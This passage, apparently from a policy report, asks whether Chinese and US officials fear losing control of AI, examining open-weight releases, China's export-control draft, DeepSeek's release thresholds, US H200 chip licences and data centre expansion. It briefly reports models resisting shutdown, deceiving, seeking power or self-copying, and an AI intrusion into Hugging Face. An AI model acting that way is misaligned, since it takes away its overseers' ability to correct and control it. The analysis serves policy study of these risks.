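Officials couldn't have known this result when they allowed the release of Kimi K3 or of the original V4, which DeepSeek had published by mid-August. But they had eleven days to consider Kimi K3 itself, because Moonshot unveiled the model on July 16 and published the weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule. On July 17 Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released this way. With that much notice and attention, the release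 can't have been an oversight.

The evidence that officials knew the releases up to August risked a loss of control is therefore weak. They had general warnings, including those in China's own AI Safety Governance Framework, but no published test showing that one of these models resisted human control. They have had such a test since November. If DeepSeek's next open model behaves in the same way and Beijing allows its release without any remedy, it will be much harder to argue that officials didn't know of the danger.

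### What Beijing gains from open weights

China's support for openness predates the models that now make it risky. Webster points out that the phrase "open source and openness", which Xi used in July 2026, goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters couldn't have foreseen today's language models. So officials could let companies publish models by leaving an existing policy in place, without deciding each time to accept a danger.

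Cheung and Wang explain that the policy still suits Beijing partly because China has much less compute than the United States. When a company publishes its weights, developers around the world can improve the model using their own time and hardware, which makes up for some of what Chinese companies lack.

Open weights also help China's chipmakers. Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. A Chinese chipmaker that has a leading model's weights can adapt its hardware and software to that model without going through the model's developer. Liang said Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's software advantage, but that it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

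A third benefit is that government agencies, banks and the military can run open models offline on their own computers, and test them and train them further on classified data. A foreign provider could see their data or cut off access. A Chinese company's closed model would keep the data in the country, but users would still depend on the company to keep the service running. At a court roundtable in May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

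The last benefit is influence abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI program built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. By July 2026 Chinese open models had more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to an official quoted in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one developer can download it many times. The US government would struggle to stop this spread because it has no legal means of controlling published weights. A US rule of January 2025 would have required export licenses for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew the rule before it took effect.

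Beijing could get some of these benefits without publication by having companies share their weights privately with ministries, the military and Huawei. That would cover offline use and much of the help to chipmakers. Only the free labor of foreign developers and the influence abroad require publication. Beijing hasn't limited access to trusted Chinese institutions in this way, which suggests that it values those two benefits highly or thinks the danger of open release is low.

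### How many people could run the largest models dangerously

A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason publication might add little danger. The engineer said that most people don't have enough compute to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security. The United States does, but it already has stronger models.

The claim is partly right. To run a model, a computer must hold its parameters in memory. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes half a byte, a common level of compression, they need 1.4 trillion bytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 billion bytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill ten chips, or twenty at one byte per parameter. Nobody will run a model that large at home, and serving thousands of users at once takes far more hardware.

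But a medium-sized company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could rent ten or twenty chips. Whether that is enough depends on the attack. Webster argues that the danger comes from model, skill and resources together. When Anthropic used its Mythos model to find serious security flaws, it also had a team of experts and a lot of compute. An open model therefore makes the most difference to attackers who have the skill, hardware and motive and lack only a better model. Webster doesn't know whether such attackers exist, and the engineer's argument leaves them out.

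The hardware requirement is more reassuring about loss of control. If a system tried to copy itself, few other computers could hold it, and their owners would probably notice if ten of their most expensive chips were suddenly busy. Even so, large data centers have thousands of suitable machines, and a single careless operator could let a system loose even if few people were able to run it.

The protection from expensive hardware also weakens over time, and the weights can't be recalled once published. If the cost of hardware halved every two years, a model that needs $2 million worth today would need only $250,000 worth in six years. Developers can also train smaller models, which need less hardware, to imitate a large one. Officials who relied on the cost of hardware would therefore have to judge how dangerous the model will be when many more people can run it. An old model may matter less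 by then if defenders have better ones, but that is a further assumption.

### Private meetings and proposals for tiers

Before Kimi K3 appeared, Beijing was already considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials began closed-door talks on the limits in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) led the talks, which involved the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Reuters reported on the meetings in July. The options ranged from a light registration scheme for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China.

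The talks covered closed models as well as open ones, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. That suggests officials were worried about more than the risks specific to publishing weights. A foreigner who uses a closed model through the internet can't modify it or remove it from its developer's control, but might misuse it or train a rival model on its answers. Limits on foreign access therefore make more sense as a response to misuse and copying than to loss of control.

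Chinese scholars had meanwhile been proposing *tiered governance*, in which stricter rules apply to more sensitive models. At the May roundtable, convened by a court under the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only file a notice with regulators. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Companies would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would publish it only within strict limits.

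Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that companies may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. As Cheung and Wang describe them, neither Chen's proposal nor Huang's includes a test of whether a model resists shutdown or evades oversight. Huang's list is about misuse, while Chen's top tier is broad enough to cover a runaway system but would also cover any technology the state simply wants to keep.

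By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience. The scholars' proposals were not government policy, but this coverage suggests officials were at least willing to let the public get used to them.

### What Announcement 48 controls

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the government's own proposal on October 16, 2026, in Announcement No. 48. The announcement (商务部, 2026) combines a draft with a temporary rule that took effect the same day.

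The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a license or not at all. The public could comment until November 15. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, the temporary rule requires companies to register in a MOFCOM system before they export any of the 40, for example by selling the rights or licensing the technology abroad. They must report the exporter, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

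Early accounts disagreed about how restrictive this was. Some people in the markets and in foreign policy asked whether China was ending AI exports. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), responded that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. An English-language article, *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), called this an "approval", but the Chinese text describes registration and doesn't mention a safety test or an official decision on whether to allow the export. The two companies finished within a week of the announcement, which left little time for a serious examination of a frontier model.

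The draft would restrict exports of large models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin (财新网) in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3 is well above that threshold but would be exempt because the draft excludes technology that is already public. The number of parameters is easy to check, but it is a rough guide to danger because a developer could build a more capable model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

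Whatever a model's size, the draft would ban Chinese companies from exporting it if it was trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would require a license if it was trained on "important data". Companies would need a license to export AI agents above a certain level of performance, and could not export them if they were mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. The draft also covers some chip designs and the fast connections that link chips in large clusters. Like the parameter limit, these criteria protect secrets and strategic industries, and they don't depend on whether a model obeys people.

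The first reason MOFCOM's spokesperson gave for listing the AI technologies was to ensure that AI is safe and controllable and always remains "under human control". But the example that followed was about misuse. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and the spokesperson warned that non-state groups could get hold of it and attack infrastructure or military systems.

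The spokesperson also used *shikong*, the word for "loss of control" in Xi's July speech. One use came in explaining the draft as a whole, which covers biomedicine and solar technology as well as AI. There the word must mean technology getting into the wrong hands, since a method for making solar cells can't become a runaway system. Later the spokesperson offered to work with other countries on the risks of AI's spread and loss of control, which could include runaway AI, but gave no details.

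Xinhua described how the draft would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad. In the next table, an *API* is a connection through which other software can use a model that stays on its developer's servers. The last column, which is not part of the draft, shows whether the developer could still take the model back.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft | Could the developer withdraw it? |
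|---|---|---|
| Website, app or API | Outside the controls | Yes |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible | Yes |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | License application | Only with the customer's cooperation |
| New open release | Automatic license | No |
| Earlier open release | Outside the controls | No |

The draft is stricter about giving a model to one known customer than about releasing it to everyone, and MOFCOM says open-source exports should go ahead more or less as soon as companies report them. A government mainly worried about losing control of AI would be strictest about new open releases, because nobody can undo them. Fear of misuse can't explain this leniency either, since a criminal can download an open model without telling anyone.

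Concern about technology leaking to rivals explains more of the draft. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who described updates to the catalogue as a way to keep core technologies from leaving the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented the controls as part of China's competition with Washington. But publication makes technology available to everyone, including rivals, so this concern alone can't explain the lenient treatment of open source. Most plausibly, Beijing wants to protect what companies keep private while preserving the benefits of what they publish.

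The automatic license could still matter later, because once the catalogue takes effect, a company would have to tell the government before publishing a very large model, and officials would have a routine chance to object. That would be useful both to a government that thinks the danger hasn't reached its threshold yet and to one that only wants to keep track of valuable technology, so we can infer little from it about what officials fear.

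Industry helped to shape the draft. Officials began preparing it in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that some of the AI controls had changed since an earlier version and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns and suggestions. We don't know whether the earlier version was stricter on open weights. If it was, the revision would resemble the one in 2023, when companies won softer terms in China's generative AI rules.

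### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that addresses loss of control much more directly than Announcement 48 does. The company says it still supports open weights, but the policy requires it to approve a model's online service and the release of its weights separately. DeepSeek could therefore decide that a model is safe enough to run on its own servers but not safe enough to publish.

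The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao 赵, 2026) reports that the definition of loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals. For each danger, the evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu 刘, 2026) gives the example that a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so is a different case from one that does it readily.

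Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model without the guardrails on its servers, as Concordia did. It then compares the model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed models, and assigns a level for each danger:

| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard safety evaluation |
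| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same committee's approval, and an analysis showing a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

The red lines come from a risk framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy and product teams, among others. The people who evaluate a model's safety must work independently of those who manage its release.

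DeepSeek's comparison with the strongest open model is a way of judging added risk. If a more dangerous model is already free to download, publishing a weaker one may change very little. But a careless competitor can in effect relax DeepSeek's rules by publishing a more dangerous model. Suppose the most dangerous open model scores 60 on some scale of danger, so a DeepSeek model that scores 58 is L1. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek can publish one that scores 73 without the extra analysis, although it would have been L2 before. The comparison also works only if the models' flaws overlap. A second model that resists shutdown in a different way, or under different conditions, could add a new danger even if its overall score were lower.

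The policy relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of its safety margins, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had followed the rules. Liu also notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

The policy's status became unclear almost at once. On December 4 the news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website. Guancha relied on copies that other people had saved and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek might have taken the document down to correct it, or because the company or someone else objected to it.

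In either case, the policy is evidence of what people at DeepSeek think. The company paid for an outside test that produced an embarrassing result, and eight days later it published rules that address that kind of behavior. This suggests genuine concern, although the rules could also reassure foreign customers. None of the reports on the policy mentions a request from officials, so the policy isn't evidence of what Beijing believes. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced steps to weaken the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. Those steps address misuse, as does most of what the government has proposed.

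### What would decide the point

Beijing's refusal to allow an open release would show that it fears losing control of AI only if that fear was the reason. Companies sometimes keep their best models closed to make more money. Alibaba did not publish the strongest version of Qwen 3.6, and Webster thinks the reasons were probably commercial. It resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. If an official blocked a model because it was too good at finding security flaws, that would show fear of misuse. If the ministry kept a model's weights from foreigners but let every Chinese company use it freely, the likelier motive would be to protect the technology.

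The most convincing evidence that Chinese officials fear losing control of AI would be a decision to block publication of a commercially valuable model because it had resisted shutdown in a test, and to limit its use inside China until the developer fixed the problem. It would be almost as informative if officials made the automatic license depend on a test for loss of control, run without guardrails, that a model had to pass before publication. DeepSeek's own policy suggests that this is practical.

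By contrast, officials would clearly have accepted a known danger if they received a report that a strong new model often resisted shutdown, saw that its developer had done nothing about it, and cleared the weights for publication anyway. That still wouldn't prove that they had no fear, but they could no longer say that nobody had warned them about that model.

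## American chip sales to China: what do they reveal?

Nvidia can't legally sell its advanced AI chips to China unless American officials grant a license. Each license is therefore a deliberate decision, whereas Beijing can let a company publish a model by not intervening. The officials who set the license terms had to write down what they wanted in return, and those terms are the best public evidence of which dangers they had in mind.

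### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits, by requiring a license. That summer it agreed to grant licenses in return for 15% of the revenue. But large Chinese orders never arrived, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter it reported that November, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call.

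On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that the government would take 25%. To collect its share as a tariff, the government has Nvidia send the chips through the United States on their way to China, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the decision, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a news report on what White House officials had considered. According to the report, the officials found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses the more advanced Blackwell chips. They also considered estimates that Huawei would make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If the report is right, the decision depended largely on how good Chinese chips already were.

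### What the January 2026 rule asks of exporters

In January 2026, a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One is on how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory. The other is on its *total processing performance* (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The TPP limit is 21,000. An H200 scores about 16,000, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips score well above the limit. In July 2026, the US government still did not allow Blackwell sales to China, according to Forkast.

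An exporter that wants case-by-case review must certify that it meets certain conditions. The table lists the main ones and the interest each seems to protect.

| What the exporter must certify | Interest it seems to protect |
|---|---|
| Exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them | American supply |
| China will get no more than half as much of that chip's computing power as American customers have received | American lead in computing capacity |
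| No military, intelligence or weapons program will get the chips or remote access to them | Military advantage |
| The buyer screens its cloud customers, and the exporter names those from China, Russia and six other places | Military advantage |
| The buyer's site has adequate physical security | Prevention of theft and smuggling |
| An independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance before export | Enforcement of the ceilings |
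| A buyer that rents out computing power won't pass on weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS | Control over who gets the models |

The second condition ties Chinese purchases to American ones. If American customers have received 2 million H200s, for example, exporters can send up to 1 million to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. But the condition doesn't limit how many chips one Chinese company can connect to train a single model.

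The condition on weights comes closest to addressing the danger of losing control. Read literally, it might stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model that it trained on H200s, since publication would give the weights to people the license doesn't name. It is unclear, though, whether "end user" covers a member of the public who downloads a file. The conditions around it concern military users, so BIS probably wanted to keep those users from getting through the cloud what they couldn't buy. The rule requires laboratory tests only for chips, not for models.

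### How many chips Washington approved and how many arrived

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under export-control law to publish normally confidential license records. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that by May 11, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 chips on 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3,444,160 that companies had asked to sell. The total combines H200s with AMD's roughly comparable MI325X chips.

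The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four account for less than a third of the total. Nvidia had asked to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s in a single application. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) objected that the Pentagon considers Alibaba and Tencent Chinese military companies. The Pentagon has also listed Baidu and BYD, but it added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes.

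BIS has also cleared the server maker Maginfra and a unit of the telecom company ZTE to buy H200s, according to Forkast, which cites a July 14 Reuters report. The committee says public reports have raised questions about possible diversion involving three firms in Nvidia's applications, including Maginfra.

Deliveries were much slower. In late February 2026, a Commerce Department official testified that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Exports were still minimal in July, but ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 chips by August, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026).

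Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter ending October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number BIS had approved by May.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping those chips to China. Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A spokesperson later said the shipments had stopped despite the approvals. Nvidia could have continued under licenses it already held, so the halt is not evidence that American officials had become more cautious.

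### Closing the routes through other countries

While Washington was deciding how many H200s to let into China, Chinese companies may have been buying better chips elsewhere. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that American officials worried Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China had legally bought servers with Blackwell chips. The loophole opened after the administration revised its export rules in May 2025, because officials didn't consistently take a subsidiary's Chinese parent into account. In May 2026 the administration issued guidance meant to close it.

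Chinese companies could also rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centers without importing them. A rule that BIS released in mid-November 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) estimates that this equals the computing power of about 750 H200s. Data centers that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips across several buildings.

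The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It removes the export-control category for AI model weights, which was left over from the Biden-era rule that the administration had already stopped enforcing.

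The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives two reasons for the new controls, stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions and protecting national security. Despite the phrase "super intelligence" in its title, the announcement doesn't mention systems that people might be unable to control.

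The day after the House committee published its figures, Bessent told CNBC that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were necessary. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). So Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to use the best American chips abroad but kept its policy of licensing H200s for China.

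### How much training the approved chips could support

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which can produce a frontier model, is a benchmark for calculating whether the approvals were large enough to affect the risk of losing control. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above that size to the government.

The chip's speed follows from the November rule. If 750 H200s make up 12 million TPP, each has a TPP of 16,000. Dividing by 16, for calculations with 16-bit numbers, gives 1,000 trillion operations a second, or 10<sup>15</sup>. Chips don't reach full speed in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes that they achieve 40% of it:

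time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed × utilization)

On all 879,868 approved chips, counting AMD's as H200s, the run would take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (879,868 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4), or about 284,000 seconds, which is a little over three days.

| Chips working together | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|
| 879,868 (all approved by May 11) | 3.3 days |
| 150,000 (approved for Tencent and its subsidiaries) | 19 days |
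| 80,000 (rough estimate of Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 25) | 36 days |
| 10,000 (Tencent's deliveries by August) | 289 days |
| 750 (threshold in the November rule) | 10.6 years |

Nobody could finish in three days, because the chips would belong to many companies and no single data center could power and connect them all. Companies would also use many of the chips to serve customers. The top row is therefore an upper bound on speed for 16-bit training, although developers who use 8-bit numbers can train up to twice as fast.

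The Tencent row is more realistic. If Tencent received every chip that BIS approved for it and used them all on one model, it could finish the run in under three weeks. DeepSeek's founder blamed China's lag on a shortage of compute, so that many chips could help Chinese developers catch up significantly sooner. Deliveries through October were smaller, but one company with all 80,000 chips could still finish the run in just over a month.

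The approvals were thus large enough that an official who feared a faster race would have had reason to object. Their size does not show whether anyone did object for that reason.

### The case for selling

The administration's arguments are mostly commercial. Trump said the H200 policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. So far the sums have been modest. The government's 25% share of the $2.4 billion in sales would be $600 million. Those sales were about 2% of the $108 billion in quarterly revenue that Nvidia forecast in August, a forecast that assumed no AI chip sales to China. If companies sold all the approved chips at $30,000 each, the government's share would rise to about $6.6 billion.

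Officials also want the world to keep building on American technology. When BIS issued the January rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said allowing the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's CUDA would have to rewrite some of it to switch to Huawei. If enough of them stay with Nvidia, Huawei will have less money to improve its chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar argument in April 2026, when he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

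Whether American sales slow Huawei down depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million chips in a year and consider one H200 as good as one Huawei chip. If Huawei can make all 3 million, every H200 that Nvidia sells takes a sale from Huawei. If Huawei can make only 1 million, the first 2 million H200s take no sales from it and give China more computing power. Officials who expected Huawei to make a few million chips had some reason to believe that American sales would hurt it.

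But Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 384 chips to match 72 of Nvidia's, so the White House's comparison of the two systems doesn't show that Huawei's individual chips are as good. At that ratio, 3 million Huawei chips would match only about 560,000 Blackwells. The select committee likewise told Lutnick that Huawei was making up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Beijing's limits on foreign chip purchases also protect some of Huawei's sales whatever Washington decides.

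The administration's other argument is that the chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). This is true of an individual H200, but a company can make up for older chips by using more of them, as Huawei does. The argument also conflicts with the previous one, which requires H200s to be good enough that Chinese developers prefer them to Huawei's chips. The better they are, the more they help China catch up.

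### The case against selling

Critics of the sales focus on China's military and the AI race. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing the day after BIS announced the January rule, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization. He also thought they would make it harder for the United States to win the AI competition, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the lawmakers and witnesses didn't expect China to overtake the United States soon but warned that more American chips would help it.

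A week later the committee voted 42–2 to advance Mast's AI Overwatch Act, Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before exporting AI chips to China and would give Congress a chance to block the sale. By July the Senate Armed Services Committee had added it to its version of the annual defense bill.

Two senior Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, based a legal argument on export-control law, which says it is American policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. In a letter quoted by Meeks's office, they pointed out that the Justice Department had described chips like the H200 as "integral to modern military applications". If that is true, it is hard to argue that the licenses follow the policy just because the chips are a few years old.

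The rule's ban on military users only partly addresses this. BIS can refuse to license a sale to a Chinese army laboratory, but it is much harder to know whether a model Tencent trained for customers later helps the army. The condition on passing on weights is meant to deal with that problem, and it relies on a Chinese company keeping a promise that the exporter made on its behalf.

The critics have the better argument as long as Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, because each H200 then adds more to Chinese capability than it takes from Huawei. If Huawei improves its chips and can make enough of them, refusing to sell would cost Nvidia revenue without keeping much computing power from China.

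### What the sales show about loss of control

None of these arguments on either side depends on whether AI might escape human control. Pottinger's objection and Trump's point about jobs would be just as strong if every AI system always obeyed its operator. The licenses are good evidence of how the administration weighed the Chinese market against China's military and technological progress, but they reveal little about whether it feared losing control of AI. The 42–2 vote for Mast's bill is equally poor evidence that members of Congress feared this.

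A government that feared losing control of AI could have refused the licenses to avoid a closer race with China, or granted them on the condition that Chinese buyers take safety precautions.

Selling chips to gain leverage makes sense only if Washington uses that leverage. In the January rule, officials asked a lot of Chinese buyers, including details of their security and promises about what they would do with model weights. They could also have required any buyer training a model above a certain size to test whether the model resists shutdown or evades oversight, and to report the result. The buyer would have done most of the work. The lack of such a requirement is better evidence of the administration's priorities than the sales are, much as China's failure to require these tests is better evidence of its priorities than its tolerance of open releases.

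The omission has two reasonable explanations. One is that BIS can have a laboratory in the United States measure a chip, but can't easily check a test that a company runs on its own model in China. However, BIS already relies on buyers' own descriptions of their customer screening and physical security, which weakens this explanation. The other is that Chinese companies might refuse the condition and buy from Huawei instead. In that case, officials would have preferred a sale without safety tests to no sale, which could equally be because they put other aims first or because they saw no danger.

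Timing is a better excuse for the January rule. BIS wrote it six months before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, when officials could more easily think of runaway AI as a distant problem. The November rule came four months after the intrusion. It applies to data centers outside China, where American officials may find inspections easier to arrange, and their operators need a license to get more chips. Yet the administration's explanation is again entirely about keeping restricted technology from China.

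Bessent is the most interesting case because he talked about human control of AI and took part in chip policy. Five days after his November speech about keeping human judgment in command, BIS released the rule on overseas data centers, which his department and the National Security Council had written. When he called the chip restrictions adequate on November 20, he did not link them to human control.

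This does not amount to hypocrisy. The November rule reduced China's access to compute, so it probably lowered the risk of a faster race, if it affected that risk at all. Bessent may also think that control of AI should be discussed in talks with Beijing and that licenses are for protecting American advantages. But if he does keep the two subjects separate, chip policy can increase the danger without anyone having decided that the benefits justify it.

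### Evidence that officials weighed the risk

The clearest evidence would be a document from the license reviews, in which BIS consults other agencies. It might estimate how much sooner the H200s would let Chinese developers train a given model, and how much less time American developers would have if they wanted to slow down. Even a conclusion that the effect was negligible would show that someone had considered the question before the approvals.

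The reasons for refusals would also help show whether American officials fear losing control of AI. Companies asked to sell about 2.56 million more chips than BIS had approved by May 11, and a BIS spokesperson said the department had told Congress about rejections as well as approvals. Turning down a buyer for its military ties or history of smuggling would be ordinary export control. But if officials turned down a buyer because it planned to train a frontier model without testing whether people could shut it down, they must have been thinking about loss of control.

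License terms could provide similar evidence. Officials who were mainly worried about runaway frontier models would care more about how many chips worked together on one model than about how many were in China. They could let Tencent use 150,000 chips to serve its customers, for example, but forbid it to connect more than 10,000 for training until it had passed a safety test. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then take more than nine months instead of 19 days. BIS knows how to write a limit of this kind, since the November rule included a threshold for linked data centers.

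The records could also support the skeptics. If an agency warned that the sales would make it harder to keep AI under control, and senior officials replied that the danger was imaginary, that would be strong evidence that those officials didn't believe in it. If nobody raised the subject, the officials who approved the sales may have seen them as a matter of trade and military power, whatever they believed about runaway AI.

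## Building computing capacity: does expansion show indifference to risk?

American export licenses affect how much compute reaches China, but both governments have done more to expand computing capacity at home. A skeptic could take this expansion as further evidence that neither government fears losing control of AI. Whether it is such evidence depends on what the new capacity is for and whether officials asked for any safety measures in return for their help.

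### Permits, land and money in the United States

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order to speed up the construction of data centers. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) covers facilities that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI. If each H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 of them. At the speed and utilization assumed for the chip sales, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 41 days. So even the smallest data center the order covers could train a frontier model.

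Trump told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. He also told agencies to shorten environmental reviews and directed the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make federal land available. The same help goes to data center suppliers, including those that provide gas turbines and semiconductors. Federal land was still part of the policy in September 2026, when Common Dreams' *Trump Administration Making Aggressive Push to Use Public Lands* (2026) reported concerns about the environmental impact of such projects and a lack of oversight.

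Private companies pay for most of the expansion. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Its IPO filing lists $800 billion in chip contracts (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). With so much private money available, the government contributes mainly by removing delays.

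### China's national network and its own chips

The Chinese government is more directly involved in planning capacity. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through almost every part of the economy. The target is for more than 70% of the relevant markets to use AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. To support this, the State Council called for better domestic chips, very large computing clusters, and a national network that matches computing capacity with demand. As part of that network, the "East-West Compute Transfer" program builds data centers in western China, where land and electricity are relatively cheap, to serve the crowded east coast.

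The computing network is also one of "six networks" in the five-year plan for 2026–30, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). A separate policy on AI and energy, translated by the Georgetown University research center CSET, sets 2027 goals for developing compute and energy together.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast program of new power construction that could help China narrow the gap in AI. Its weak point is chips. American policy therefore concentrates on permits and power, while Chinese policy concentrates on chips and on linking scattered data centers. Each government is working on its own bottleneck, as one would expect whatever its officials think about runaway AI.

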